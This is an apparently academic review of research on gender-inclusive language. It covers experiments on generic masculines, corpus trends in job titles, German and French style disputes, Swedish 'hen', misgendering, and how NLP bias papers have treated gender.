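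The difference matters for English, where articles have no gender and only the second explanation could apply. Lindqvist and colleagues (2019) had people read short descriptions of job candidates in English or Swedish, and found that "he/she" gave a more balanced impression than "the applicant" or singular "they". This result favours the second explanation. But grammar seems to have an effect of its own in French. In one of the five studies in Brauer and Landry (2008), people imagined a typical member of a profession. They described more women when the instructions used the feminine "cette personne" (this person) than when they used the masculine "individu" (individual), although both words can refer to anyone.

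Several French experiments found little or no bias after neutral forms. Richy and Burnett removed the gender from "journaliste" by writing "l'imperturbable journaliste" (the unflappable journalist), and readers' ratings were close to balanced. Tibblin and colleagues asked people to estimate the percentage of women in various groups, and the averages were between 49.1% and 50.0% for every inclusive form, neutral or paired. Spinelli and colleagues reply that such tasks may not be sensitive enough to detect a small bias. The results may also be compatible, since a person who estimates that half of all acrobats are women can still picture a man first and need a tenth of a second to adjust.

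*Beyond She and He* (2025), a review of research on pronouns, concludes that both "he or she" and neutral pronouns reduce the bias that masculine pronouns cause. However, neutral wording often leaves some of the male default in place, and mentioning women explicitly removes more of it. A developer who wants readers of a system's output to think of women therefore has some reason to prefer paired masculine and feminine forms, at least in French and German.

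Forms that go beyond two genders can also bring women to mind. The gender star did slightly better than pairs in Brohmer and colleagues' experiment. In Argentina, Stetie and Zunino tested 538 people on Spanish nouns with the usual masculine "-o" and the newer endings "-x" and "-e", as in "les enfermeres" (the nurses). Participants chose which people each noun could refer to. They overwhelmingly chose a mixed group after "-x" or "-e" and mostly chose men after the masculine. The options named only women and men, so the answers don't show whether anyone thought of non-binary people.

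### Exclusion and interest in jobs

Masculine wording can do harm if it puts women off a job advertisement, whereas thinking of fewer women when naming singers does no obvious harm. Bem and Bem raised this possibility in 1973 with experiments on job advertisements, and *Examining the glottal stop as a mark of gender-inclusive language in German* cites them as early evidence that male-biased wording affects motivation and career choice.

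A later American experiment by Stout and Dasgupta (2011) bears directly on the argument that masculine generics exclude women. *The impact of gender-exclusive language on women's anticipated ostracism* (Rosenberger and Claypool, 2023) explains that some participants read wording that referred to both men and women, while others read wording that referred only to men. Brohmer and colleagues report that female undergraduates who read a job advertisement with only masculine pronouns expected to belong less, identified less with the job and felt less motivated to pursue it. The experiment measured how women expected to feel, so the finding would hold even if every reader understood that "he" included her.

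Experiments with children and teenagers have had broadly similar results. Vervecken and colleagues gave primary-school children the names of jobs that people associate with men. When the names were masculine rather than paired, the children thought women less likely to succeed in the jobs, and the girls were less interested in the jobs. Chatard and colleagues gave French job descriptions to fourteen- and fifteen-year-olds. Both girls and boys felt more capable of training for a job when its title was in a paired form such as "mécanicien/mécanicienne" (mechanic). Masculine titles don't exclude boys, so something else about the paired titles may have raised the boys' confidence, perhaps by making the jobs seem more open to everyone.

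All these results are about feelings and intentions, but the University of Exeter's *No evidence that using gender inclusive language alone helps women* describes an experiment that measured behaviour. Researchers gave large samples of English and German speakers instructions in either masculine or inclusive language (paired forms or "they"), then tested how competitive the participants were and how willing they were to lead. The wording made no detectable difference to women or men.

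The Exeter result doesn't refute Stout and Dasgupta's. A woman who reads "he" throughout a job advertisement may reasonably conclude that the firm expects to hire a man, but she can't learn anything about where she will work from the instructions for an experiment. The Exeter result is still evidence against the broader hope that inclusive wording will by itself make women more likely to compete or lead.

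### Null results and costs to readers

Some experiments have found no male bias. *Are Second Person Masculine Generics Easier to Process for Men*, a study of Polish, says that masculine generics are more likely to evoke images of men, but names Cole and colleagues and Redl and colleagues as exceptions. Doyen and Todirascu cite studies for the majority view that native speakers do not process the masculine as truly generic, including two from 2024, one by Rothermund and Strack and one of brain responses by Glim and colleagues.

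German critics object more to the method than to particular findings. In a Worldcrunch article, the linguist Gisela Zifonun argues that tests in one or a few contexts can't show whether people generally associate the generic masculine with men. Ewa Trutkowski adds that no study has examined what the same word suggests across different sentences. Their objection is reasonable because ordinary text usually gives readers other clues to who is meant, which typical test sentences deliberately leave out.

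A third linguist, Franz Rainer, says in the same article that the male bias is usually small. In Brohmer and colleagues' data, whether it looks small depends on which alternative is compared with the masculine. Their neutral request brought in about 19% more women than the masculine did, a modest gain, while the capital I roughly doubled the number.

Reformers also have to show that the new forms don't make texts hard to read. In 2002 the Académie française, which sets norms for French, said that writing both the masculine and the feminine is useless and disrupts reading. Gygax and Gesto (2007) tested the claim about reading with five short texts, each about an occupation that it mentioned three times. Readers slowed down at the first unfamiliar form, but they quickly got used to it and returned to a normal pace.

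*A Systematic Review of the Effects of Gender-Fair Language in German* (2025) covers 38 studies. On the whole, alternatives to the masculine did not significantly impair comprehension, reading time or text quality, and they had positive effects on how readers thought of women and non-binary people. But *What affects people's use of and attitudes toward gender-inclusive language?* (2025), a review of a broader literature, mentions studies in which inclusive forms impaired comprehension under specific conditions or only partly reduced the bias. Tibblin and colleagues' 2026 eye-tracking study of French, which appears in the University of Fribourg's *Publications scientifiques*, is titled *Recognized but harder to integrate*. Slower reading at one word matters little in a letter, but the delays could add up in a document with a contracted pair in every line.

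Some German speakers pronounce the gender star as a glottal stop, a brief pause before the feminine ending. *Examining the glottal stop* reports two experiments with 1,188 listeners, who judged whether sentences about women or men were sensible continuations of what they had heard. After the glottal stop, they made fewer mistakes with sentences about women than with sentences about men. Speakers use this form to include everyone, but like the capital I in writing, it biased people towards women, probably because the feminine ending follows the pause.

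### Brief tasks and lasting attitudes

The laboratory evidence is strongest on what comes to mind just after someone reads a word. Brohmer and colleagues' questionnaire took about eight minutes. A person who names Angela Merkel because the question said "Politikerinnen und Politiker" may not have changed their opinion of women in politics or how they would vote.

The inclusive wording may not have worked by changing associations. Brohmer and colleagues acknowledge that some participants may have noticed it and decided that their answers ought to include women. If so, they were complying with what they took to be a request, and the effect might disappear without one. If the wording instead works by association, years of exposure might gradually weaken the link between a job and men. Testing people once, just after they have read a few sentences, can't show whether the effect is temporary or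 the start of a lasting change.

The closest thing to a long-term test comes from Norway, where a policy of neutralisation led speakers to drop feminine role nouns over about thirty years and use the old masculine form for everyone. Gabriel and Gygax (2008) repeated the sentence-continuation experiment with Norwegian students, all born after the policy began. The students followed the stereotype for strongly stereotyped roles, as English readers had, but they still favoured men for neutral roles, which English readers had not. Gabriel and Gygax called this an "aftertaste" of the older grammar.

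Without results from before the reform, it is impossible to tell how much the policy achieved. It may have weakened a bias that was once as strong as the one in French and German. But Norwegian students who had grown up with masculine nouns as the words for everyone still associated them with men. This suggests that Pusch's proposal to abolish the German feminine ending, which would also have made the masculine noun the word for everyone, might not have removed the bias.

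## Records of usage: which reforms took hold

English writers have adopted some of the reformers' proposals and largely ignored others. The evidence comes from corpora, large searchable collections of real text. Comparing corpora from different years shows which words became more common, though usually not why.

Generic "he" has declined the most. *Shifting social norms as a driving force for linguistic change* (2024), a paper on language and gender in the German parliament, cites many studies that found English writers using singular "they" more and generic "he" less. It quotes Earp's 2012 conclusion that the use of masculine generics had "fallen dramatically". Measuring that decline directly requires reading each "he" in context to decide whether it refers to a particular man. Many corpus studies count every "he" instead, which makes their results harder to interpret.

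### British writing from 1931 to 2006

Baker (2010), in *Will Ms ever be as frequent as Mr?*, compared four corpora of British press, fiction, general prose and academic writing, from 1931, 1961, 1991 and 2006. Each had a million words and the same mix of genres, so differences between them are unlikely to come from the choice of texts.

Masculine pronouns became less common after 1961, while "she" and "her" became slightly more common, according to Linguistics Research Digest (2013), a blog that summarises academic papers. Language reform explains only part of this change. "I" and "you" also increased as written English became more conversational, which may have left less room for "he", generic or otherwise. The Society Pages (2010), a sociology site that published some of Baker's graphs, reports that masculine pronouns still outnumbered feminine ones mainly because writers discussed men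 more, and to a lesser extent because they used generic "he".

Paired pronouns such as "he or she" and "s/he" became more common between 1961 and 1991, then fell to less than half their 1991 total by 2006. They were rare even at their peak. Writers may have found them clumsy, or switched to singular "they", which serves the same purpose in one word.

Among job titles, "chairman" was the most common form in every period, though use of "chair" rose in 2006. "Spokesman" also remained much more common than "spokesperson". Baker found that "spokesman" rarely if ever referred to a woman, so its frequency may partly reflect how many men held the job rather than use of the word as a masculine generic.

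"Ms" was still very rare in 2006, although the word was widely known. The other titles had declined, "Mr" most of all, because British writers increasingly preferred "William Smith" or "Bill Smith" to "Mr Smith". Baker suggested that gendered titles could become rare within about thirty years if the trend continued. This would achieve the reformers' aim that women not have to reveal their marital status, but mostly because people had become less formal.

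Baker wanted more than equal frequency. "Men" and "women" had become about equally common by 2006, but Baker found that writers seldom applied adjectives such as "successful" or "powerful" to women. They also used "girl" for adults more often than "boy", and often in a disparaging or sexual way.

Baker concluded that a replacement does best when it sounds natural and comes from an existing word, as "chair" does, and that people are suspicious of newly invented forms such as "Ms" and "-person". A commenter on the linguistics blog Language Hat rejects even "chair", saying he "will not be sat upon", and insists on "Mr. Chairman" for himself and "Mme. Chairwoman" for a woman.

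### Job titles in online news

Neutral job titles did much better in the following decade. James and Rawlins (2024), in *Gender-specific and gender-neutral language trends in the AP Stylebook*, searched more than ten billion words of online news for five families of titles. They calculated each form's share of its family for every year from 2010 to 2021.

| Family | Most common form in the early 2010s | Most common form in 2021 | Detail |
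| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| spokes- | spokesman | spokesperson | In 2019, "spokesperson" led by 43.5% to 42.9% |
| business- | businessman | business owner | "Business owner" reached 50.3% in 2020 |
| congress- | congressman | member of Congress | The neutral form led only narrowly |
| council- | council member | council member | Its share peaked at 52% in 2020 |
| chair- | chairman | chairman | The search left out "chair" |

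"Spokesperson" is the best evidence of a reform taking hold, because it means the same as "spokesman" apart from gender. "Business owner" is a poorer match for "businessman", since a salaried executive may own no business. The jump in "business owner" in 2020 may also be partly due to the pandemic, when reporters wrote a great deal about the owners of small firms. The result for "chairman" probably understates the reform, because James and Rawlins could not separate "chair" the title from "chair" the furniture.

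Their results support Baker's point about natural-sounding words. "Spokesperson" was the only "-person" form that writers preferred, and the search included no other neutral alternative to it. Writers chose a more ordinary phrase where they could, and "councilperson" never exceeded 1.47 uses per million words.

James and Rawlins also checked whether writers were following style guide instructions. The Associated Press (AP), an American news agency, publishes the stylebook that most American journalists use. Its 2011 edition required "chairman" or "spokesman" for a man "or the office in general", which made the masculine generic a rule, and it kept "spokesperson" out of ordinary text. The 2017 edition allowed "spokesperson" if the individual or organisation preferred it. "Spokesperson" overtook "spokesman" in 2019, before AP had made it the normal choice. AP had done so by February 2022.

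Usage therefore changed before the official recommendation did, although the limited permission of 2017 may have encouraged some editors. However, the corpus includes news from many English-speaking countries, where plenty of journalists never followed AP, so some of the apparent departures from the rule may have come from people it didn't apply to.

### Old meanings in new words

A reformed word can spread without doing what reformers wanted. In *Gender-based language reform and the social construction of meaning*, Ehrlich and King (1992) examined what helps and hinders reform and found that, without wider social change, people end up using neutral forms only for women. O'Neill (2021) explains this finding in *He, (s)he/she, and they*, as part of a review of reformers' beliefs about language.

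Suppose a college newsletter regularly prints titles like "Ann Lee, chairperson of history" and "Paul Reed, chairman of physics". Its readers would learn that "chairperson" means "chairwoman" and that the ordinary title, "chairman", remains for men. A word count would still show progress, because half of the titles are neutral in form.

In a follow-up, *Feminist meanings and the (de)politicization of the lexicon* (1994), Ehrlich and King found similar problems with "spokesperson", singular "they", "he or she" and "Ms". According to Linguistics Research Digest, people often associate "Ms" with divorced women or lesbians, so the title can suggest things about a woman's private life that it was designed not to reveal.

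Readers can also restore the male meaning themselves. Loureiro-Porto and Hiltunen, in *Democratization and Gender-neutrality in English(es)*, describe a study, cited by Ehrlich and King, in which people tended to assume that an unmarked noun referred to a man even when the pronoun was "they" or "he or she". That fits the French and Swedish experiments in which neutral wording only partly removed the male default.

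Ehrlich and King still supported reform. They wanted it to accompany other measures for equality, and they thought that a speaker who chooses a non-sexist word changes something in the conversation, whatever happens in society at large.

The practice of reserving "-person" words for women seems to have weakened, at least for "spokesperson". In the 2019 news figures, "spokesperson" and "spokeswoman" together made up about 57% of mentions in this word family. If journalists had used "spokesperson" only for women, women would have accounted for about 57% of the mentions, just two years after "spokesman" was still clearly the most common form. More likely, many of these spokespersons were men, or people whose gender the journalist did not know. Confirming this would require identifying the people in a sample of the mentions.

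### German and French

German writers have more forms to choose from, and none has displaced the others. Besides pairs and the gender star, they can use plural nouns made from verbs or adjectives, such as "die Studierenden" (the people studying). These are neutral because German articles show no gender in the plural. In the singular, the writer still has to choose between "der Studierende" for a man and "die Studierende" for a woman. The newspaper *Die Zeit* has used some feminine nouns for everyone in recent years.

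*Less than one percent of words would be affected by gender-inclusive language* (Müller-Spitzer, Ochs and colleagues, 2024) cites several small-scale studies that found a decline in masculine generics and a rise in inclusive forms. Large-scale counts are scarce, partly because software cannot yet tell generic masculine nouns from specific ones.

The team therefore read 261 press texts by hand and marked every word that a gender-inclusive rewrite would change. Most of the texts came from the German news agency DPA and the rest from three magazines, and all were written before DPA announced in 2021 that it would adopt gender-neutral language. On average, less than 1% of the words needed changing. The DPA reports in the sample averaged 266 words, so a typical one would need fewer than three changes. Job advertisements and employment contracts mention people more often, so they would probably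 need more.

Whether a feminine job title catches on depends partly on its ending. German "-in" is routine and attaches to most masculine nouns for people. The endings "-euse" and "-öse" can suggest someone sexualised or frivolous, and Italians associate "-essa" with lower status than the masculine equivalent, as O'Neill reports. Using one of these last three endings makes a woman visible but can also lower her standing.

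In France, official bodies have accepted feminine job titles but resisted contracted pairs such as "étudiant·e". In 2019 the Académie française, which had long opposed feminine titles, approved a report accepting them. In 2021 the education ministry endorsed feminine titles for women's jobs but told schools not to use the raised dot.

### Style rules and bans

American institutions adopted reform early. In 1977, the American Psychological Association (APA) issued guidelines on non-sexist language for its journals, and the publisher John Wiley & Sons issued its own. Other professions borrowed APA's guidelines. ASHA's *Gender Equality in Language Use*, for speech and hearing specialists, contains a modified version of them. Publishers, trade unions and universities have since largely accepted such recommendations. APA now encourages singular "they", while the Modern Language Association and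 the *Chicago Manual of Style* allow it but prefer rephrasing the sentence.

Some linguists consider these reforms unnatural. Roger Lass, whom Loureiro-Porto and Hiltunen quote, called the avoidance of sexist pronouns "an ideological excrescence". He argued that generic "he" was the only pronoun he could use without thinking, so using any alternative was a deliberate act. That may well be true of his own English, but Bodine's history of singular "they" suggests that it doesn't hold for English speakers in general. A form that one generation has to use consciously may also come naturally to the next.

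The German dispute is mostly about symbols inside words. Opponents regard the masculine generic as already neutral. They argue that the star and colon are spelling mistakes because the official rules do not include them, and that these symbols make texts harder to read for children, language learners and people with impaired sight. Supporters reply that readers don't treat the masculine as neutral, and that paired nouns leave out people who are neither women nor men. German law has recognised these people with a third gender option since 2018.

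The opponents are right about the official spelling, but their argument does not apply to paired forms or nouns like "Studierende". Müller-Spitzer and colleagues think such small changes are unlikely to be a serious barrier to reading. Their average is reassuring for most readers, but it doesn't measure how well a child who struggles to read copes with the few words that do change.

In April 2024 Bavaria banned the star, colon and underscore from the official writing of its authorities, including schools. Paired and neutral nouns remained legal. In June 2026, according to Antenne Bayern's *Freie Wähler verhindern Gender-Regelung in Hochschulgesetz*, the science ministry failed to add a clause to the university law stating that examiners may neither require gender spellings nor consider them in marking. Taken literally, the clause would also have stopped examiners from marking a student down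 for using the star. The minister, Markus Blume, said that students had complained to the ministry and needed protection from people who demanded non-standard spelling. The smaller governing party, the Free Voters, vetoed the clause because it saw no problem to solve. Student representatives at several universities had said two years earlier that they had never dealt with such a complaint.

Austria's right-wing Freedom Party (FPÖ) went further the next month with a motion to make textbooks follow official spelling. In its press release *Gender-Zwang an Schulen ist ein Anschlag auf die Bildung unserer Kinder!* (2026), the party argues that the newer forms harm children with learning difficulties and those from migrant families.

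In the United States, President Trump's July 2025 order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, requires federal agencies to buy only language models that follow two principles, truth-seeking and ideological neutrality. Developers may not deliberately build partisan judgments into a model's answers unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. The order does not mention job titles or prescribe pronouns, but it lists "transgenderism" and "unconscious bias" among the ideas it objects to, and criticizes a model whose answer rejected misgendering even to prevent a nuclear apocalypse.

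Supporters of the order want government software to be accurate and free of its developers' politics. Critics answer that the government is imposing its own politics by deciding what counts as neutral. Gendered wording shows why the standard is hard to apply. If Cameron is right that "chairman" and "chairperson" both now sound like taking a side, no form of the title will seem neutral to every reader, except perhaps "chair".

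### Old and new usage in training text

A model trained on the last decade or so of news learns from both years when "spokesman" was the usual word and years when "spokesperson" was. If its training text includes older books, it also learns from periods when generic "he" was a rule. A developer who wants a model to follow current usage therefore has to select for that usage or correct for the older text. Even recent text is mixed, since "chairman" was still common in 2021.

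Adding more of the new words may not be enough. A model trained on many newsletters like the one about Ann Lee and Paul Reed would see "chairperson" often, but mostly near "she". A developer could check for this by comparing

p(she | The chairperson said that) with p(she | The chair said that).

If the first is much higher, the model has probably learned "chairperson" as a word for women, however often it uses it.

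## Reforms for non-binary people and what those people report

"He or she" was once a reform, but it leaves out non-binary people much as "he" left out women. *What do they mean?*, a systematic review of research on "they", criticises both "he" and "he or she" as unrepresentative.

Paired pronouns also seem to narrow whom readers imagine. Renström describes experiments in which people read about someone and then chose a photograph of the person they thought the text described. Some photographs showed conventional-looking women and men, and others showed people who looked less conventional. Participants favoured the conventional-looking people after reading "he/she", but showed no preference after reading the Swedish neutral pronoun "hen". Photographs are a rough measure, since a non-binary person can look entirely conventional.

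Ansara and Hegarty (2014), in *Methodologies of misgendering*, connect the older reform to the newer one by counting masculine generics as misgendering, because "he" puts people in a gender category they don't identify with. Anyone can be misgendered, but it happens especially often to transgender people. They also examine four influential papers on sexist language, including Hyde's and Gastil's, which had helped discredit generic "he".

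### Coined pronouns and a new use of "they"

English speakers were inventing neutral pronouns long before non-binary people had any public voice. Apolitical's *Why Sweden's gender neutral pronoun is a model to follow* counts more than 100 failed attempts to introduce one over a century and a half, including "thon", a contraction of "that one". In Scene's *Gender-inclusive pronouns have been around for centuries, says Surrey academic*, the literary scholar Lena Mattheis traces singular "they" and other unconventional pronouns through centuries of fiction, poetry and memoir. This history disproves the charge that such pronouns are a recent fad, but the failures show how hard it is to establish a new one. *Introducing a gender-neutral pronoun in a natural gender language* (Gustafsson Sendén, Bäck and Lindqvist, 2015) explains that pronouns form a small grammatical system, so a new one disturbs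 the others in a way that a new noun does not.

"They" had the advantage of already being in the language. Writers have used it for someone of unknown gender since the late 1300s, but its use for a particular non-binary person, as in "Lex took a nap; they were very tired", is recent. According to Renström, people judge the older use more grammatical and less offensive. When participants filled in a missing pronoun in sentences about a named person, they tended to write "he" or "she", even when the name was gender-neutral.

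Some of this resistance may come from unfamiliarity, since the use of "they" for an unknown person is several centuries older than its use for a non-binary person. But many people in one survey accepted the older use and rejected the newer one, often objecting that only two genders exist. Evidence that the public accepts singular "they" therefore doesn't show that it accepts the people who have chosen it as their pronoun.

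Neopronouns such as "xe" and "ze" can't be mistaken for a plural, but few people know them. In 2022 almost all the Americans in one study knew that "they" could refer to a non-binary person, while only about a quarter recognised "ze". Some readers in another study took "ze" for a misspelling of "he".

In languages with grammatical gender, a new pronoun is not enough to avoid gendering someone, because other words also mark gender. A French speaker who calls a friend "iel" still has to choose between "content" and "contente" to say that the friend is happy. Reformers therefore also change endings, as in the German "Akademiker\*innen" and the Spanish "enfermeres". Renström cites research in which non-binary speakers of Italian reported difficulty expressing their identity, and similar findings for French.

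### Neutral words or chosen words

The linguist Lal Zimman has spent more than ten years studying transgender communities in the United States, mostly in West Coast cities. *Transgender language reform* (Zimman, 2017) reports that members of these communities almost universally treat each person as the authority on their own gender, and therefore on which gendered words others should use for them. They recommend asking people which pronouns they use, and choosing neutral words when asking is impractical. Both practices apply to everyone, because people can't reliably tell who is transgender by looking.

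Asking about pronouns is less intrusive than asking about gender. Zimman imagines a trans woman who goes by "she" among friends but has only begun to come out. In class she might give "she", "they" or even "he", depending on how safe she feels. The other students learn how to refer to her, and she doesn't have to explain her identity.

Zimman also explains why misgendering is hard to correct. If someone says "That woman is a professor" and a listener replies "No, she's not", the reply sounds like a denial that she is a professor. The speaker has taken the gender for granted, so anyone who wants to dispute it has to interrupt the conversation to say so.

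In most sentences this approach leads to the same wording as feminist neutralisation. Zimman would change "both women and men" to "all students" in a sentence about college sports teams, and a feminist editor of the 1970s could have made the same change. The two reforms differ when someone has chosen a gendered word. In *Analyzing values about gendered language reform in LLMs' revisions*, a study of how language models apply both reforms, Watson, Wang and colleagues (2025) explain that feminist reformers recommend neutral role nouns for everyone, while trans-inclusive reformers keep the gendered noun if the person wants it. Citing Ansara and Hegarty, they describe degendering as a form of misgendering. According to Zimman, a neutral word can have this effect because, where speakers normally mark gender, avoiding it also conveys a message.

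Suppose a trans woman called Dana runs a software firm and describes herself as a businesswoman. A reporter who calls her a "businessman" misgenders her, which both reforms forbid. Under feminist neutralisation the reporter should write "business owner", because Dana's gender has nothing to do with running a firm, but under Zimman's principle the reporter should write "businesswoman", because Dana uses that word for herself. If the reporter didn't know her preference and couldn't ask, Zimman would recommend the neutral term too.

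Suppose the article also mentions "businessman Tom" and "businesswoman Ruth" but calls Dana a "business owner". The term is accurate, but she is the only one without a gendered title, and readers may conclude that the reporter doesn't accept her as a woman. Calling all three "business owners" avoids singling her out, although she still doesn't get the word she chose. A program that replaces every "businesswoman" would treat the three alike in this article, but it would also overwrite Dana's description of herself on her website.

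Dana's choice to keep "businesswoman" conflicts with neutralisation, but not with feminism as a whole. Someone who favours feminisation would also keep the word, and the reformers' argument that people deserve a say in the words that describe them supports Dana's choice too.

### Should everyone be "they"?

*Scientific American* published a similar disagreement about pronouns. Abigail Saguy and Julie Williams had proposed calling everyone "they", arguing that gendered pronouns draw attention to gender where it is irrelevant and so encourage discrimination. Alex Hanna and three co-authors replied in *Actually, We Should Not All Use They/Them Pronouns* that gender is an important part of many transgender people's identity and that actively avoiding it is a form of violence. They argued that the proposal would erase some women's recognition as women, which they had fought through years of official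 paperwork to get. They also doubted its benefits, since speakers of Bangla, which has no gendered pronouns, still find out people's gender by asking extra questions or using gendered nouns.

In *We Should All Use They/Them Pronouns ... Eventually*, Saguy, Williams and colleagues answered with a story from an interview. An airport security officer said "Thank you, sir" or "Thank you, ma'am" to every passenger except one gender-nonconforming person, who got only "Thank you" and felt stigmatised. The researchers agree that this was wrong, but they would have the officer say "Thank you" to everyone. They think that trans women want to be called "she" mainly because other women are, and that shared neutral pronouns would let people decide when to disclose their gender.

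There is also a practical case for a shared pronoun. If every gender has its own, speakers have too many pronouns to learn and will make mistakes. But a single pronoun for all non-binary people groups together genders that may have little in common, while women and men each have their own.

Saguy and colleagues are persuasive that the insult at the airport came from the contrast. Their claim about why trans women want "she" is harder to accept without evidence, because someone may value a word for how it describes her as well as for the equality it brings. An experiment described by Renström gives them some support. Participants read descriptions of organisations with different equal-opportunity statements. Those from gender minorities felt more secure when the statement treated gender as irrelevant or as diverse, so neutral wording addressed to everyone did not seem to alienate them. But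 the experiment tested general statements about recruitment, which are quite different from a colleague replacing the word someone uses for themselves.

The two sides differ less in practice than the titles of their papers suggest. Saguy and colleagues want "they" to be the default pronoun now, but want it used for everyone only in the long run. They also don't defend ignoring a person's request for a particular pronoun.

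### Swedish "hen"

Sweden has the best records of how a population responds to a new pronoun. The linguist Rolf Dunås proposed "hen" in a newspaper in 1966 as a convenient replacement for "he or she", modelling it on the Finnish "hän". Wojahn, in *Ten years with hen*, dates its adoption by transgender and queer activists to the 1990s, but Renström places it in the early 2010s. The pronoun became famous in 2012, when a children's book used it for the main character and the book's publishers argued in the press that gendered pronouns restrict children.

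Opponents replied that children would be confused about their own gender. One large newspaper banned "hen" from its news reports, while an entertainment magazine used it for everyone throughout an issue. Some feminists objected too, including a professor of literature who argued that "hen" hides women, the usual feminist complaint against neutralisation. The Language Council of Sweden advised against the word in 2012, accepted it with caution the next year, and included it in its guidelines for public authorities in 2014. The Swedish Academy's dictionary added it in 2015.

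Between 2012 and 2015, Gustafsson Sendén and colleagues asked 686 people for their opinion of "hen". Opinions were polarised, so the table shows the share of respondents at each end of a seven-point scale.

| Year | Participants | Where researchers found them | Very negative | Very positive |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2012 | 184 | Stockholm's central station | 56.5% | 17.4% |
| 2013 | 271 | The same station and Lund University | 26.1% | 40.4% |
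| 2014 | 40 | The city of Lund | 17.5% | 32.5% |
| 2015 | 190 | Internet forums | 9.6% | 68.9% |

Each year's respondents were different people, and the 2015 group had answered an online advertisement, so they probably cared more than most about gender and language. The year still predicted attitudes after the researchers controlled for age, politics, sexism and interest in gender issues. Use of "hen" changed less than attitudes towards it. The share who never or almost never used the word fell from half in 2013 to a quarter in 2015, but the share who used it often stayed at about one in ten.

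*Pronouns Beyond the Binary* (Gustafsson Sendén, Renström and Lindqvist, 2021) confirms the direction of change with representative surveys of 1,212 people in 2015 and 2,009 in 2018. Attitudes improved, and about half the population used "hen" in 2018, 14 percentage points more than in 2015. Use in 2015 was therefore roughly 36%, whereas three-quarters of the online volunteers that year had reported using the word at least occasionally. The surveys may have asked the question differently, but the gap is a reason for caution about results from volunteers.

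Remsö, Bäck and Renström (2025), in *A Sexist Language?*, combined representative surveys from 2015, 2018 and 2021, covering 4,987 people in total. Men were more negative about the word than others in every survey and used it less. Renström reports that attitudes improved less between 2018 and 2021 than before, and mainly among middle-aged and older people, which suggests that the word was spreading beyond the young.

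The surveys asked about "hen" in general, so a favourable answer could come from someone who likes it as a short form of "he or she" but would never use it for a non-binary colleague. Renström, Lindqvist and Sendén (2022), in *The multiple meanings of the gender-inclusive pronoun hen*, separated the two uses and got mixed results. Participants slightly preferred "hen" for non-binary people in a study of 2,145 people, but preferred the general use in a study of 297. When researchers examined one newspaper's articles from the early debate, they found that 85% of uses were general and 15% referred to transgender people.

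### Misgendering and wellbeing

The Swedish surveys mostly record what women and men think of the word, while studies of misgendering draw on reports from people who experience it. Two online studies, with 115 and 134 transgender participants, linked misgendering to more negative feelings, a weaker sense of authenticity and a stronger sense of stigma. The first study also linked it to higher social self-esteem, which doesn't fit a simple account of harm. Each study measured everything in the same questionnaire, so the results can't establish which came first. Misgendering may make people unhappy, or people who already feel stigmatised may notice it more.

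Experiments show that people do selectively avoid pronouns when describing transgender people. In two experiments, with 600 and 593 participants, people described someone who either had or had not disclosed a transgender identity. They were more likely to misgender transgender women and men, and to degender them by leaving out pronouns. When participants learned a transgender woman's pronoun, they degendered her less often. But providing pronouns didn't significantly reduce misgendering, so listing "she/her" in a profile doesn't guarantee that others will use it.

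### Non-binary people on language technology

*Harms of Gender Exclusivity and Challenges in Non-Binary Representation in Language Technologies* (Dev, Monajatipoor and colleagues, 2021) reports an anonymous, unpaid survey that asked non-binary people what harm they saw in language software. The 19 respondents heard of it through social media and mailing lists. All knew something about AI, and all but two were white. Sixteen used "they", five "she", three "he" and one "xe", and six used more than one set. Even in this small group, rewriting every pronoun as "they" would override some people's choices.

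The respondents tried one program that identified names in a text, one that worked out whom a pronoun referred to, and one that translated text. For each task, at least sixteen of the nineteen saw or could imagine a bad outcome for non-binary people, and they rated the harm from translation as the most severe. Misgendering was a common concern in all three.

Some of their examples are simple errors. If one sentence says that Alice Smith plays for a soccer team and the next says that "they" scored the most goals, a program may link "they" to the team rather than to Smith. Another program failed to recognise "A Boyd" as a person's name. A translation system rendered "kathoey", an accepted Thai word for trans people, as the offensive "ladyboy".

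Others are predictions about what such errors could lead to. A program that screens job applications might reject one because it doesn't recognise the applicant's name. A count of a scholar's citations might miss those that use "xe". Automated marking might penalise a student for using singular "they", and an insurer's system might refuse a claim because the patient's pronouns don't seem to match the diagnosis.

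Respondents also objected to treating all non-binary people as a single third gender. A developer who adds "they" to a list containing "he" and "she" therefore addresses only part of their complaint.

The survey is good evidence of kinds of harm, but not of how common they are. The questions were about what could go wrong, so the answers mix experience with speculation, and the programs predate today's chatbots. Nineteen people are too few for a reliable percentage. Even if they had been a random sample, sixteen out of nineteen would be compatible with a true figure anywhere from about 60% to 97%. The respondents were volunteers who knew about AI, and people with a grievance may have been more willing to answer. Dev and colleagues describe the survey as a test of their questions and the first of a series. They acknowledge that it provides little information about non-binary people who are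 not white, not fluent in English or not familiar with AI.

A small sample of volunteers can still establish that a problem exists. Even if only one person reports that a program fails to connect "they" with Alice Smith, a developer can reproduce the error. Volunteers can also point out problems that an engineer who has never used "xe" might not think to test. Ordinary representative surveys can't easily replace these samples, because they include too few non-binary people. If one person in a hundred were non-binary, the Swedish survey of 2,009 people would have included about twenty, roughly as many as responded to Dev and colleagues.

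## Surveys of NLP papers: how far feminist scholarship was used

Bartl and Leavy make the most direct claim that NLP has neglected feminist linguistics. They write that more and more papers use strategies of feminist language reform, but that these papers rarely acknowledge the feminist and queer linguistics behind the strategies, and that it informs the research even less often. They name three exceptions and give no figures. Other researchers have surveyed the NLP literature on bias and reported counts, but none tested exactly this claim.

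### How 176 papers treated gender

*Theories of “Gender” in NLP Bias Research* (Devinney, Björklund and Björklund, 2022) is the closest test of how far NLP papers used feminist scholarship. The three researchers, whose backgrounds cover computer science, linguistics and gender studies, read 176 papers on finding or reducing gender bias. They collected 126 of these in the summer of 2020, including 115 from the list that Blodgett and colleagues had compiled for their survey. In September 2021 they searched databases for newer work, found 85 suitable papers and read 50 of them, chosen at random.

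For each paper, they recorded how the authors explained gender, how they measured bias, and what they used as evidence of gender, such as pronouns, first names or word lists. They also noted the technology, the languages, whether gender was the main subject, and whether the authors acknowledged more than two genders. A paper could receive several codes under one heading. The table gives the main results for gender.

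| Code | Meaning | First round (126 papers) | Second round (50 papers) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Binary | Considers only women and men | 118 (94%) | 41 (82%) |
| Underspecified | Never explains gender, though the method implies a view of it | 62 (49%) | 24 (48%) |
| Undefined | Gives too little detail for a reader to infer any view | 7 (6%) | 2 (4%) |
| Essentialist | Assumes a fundamental difference between women and men | 12 (10%) | 1 (2%) |
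| Social construct | Acknowledges that gender varies or is socially constructed | 2 (2%) | 4 (8%) |
| Trans-inclusive | Takes transgender people into account | 1 (1%) | 7 (14%) |
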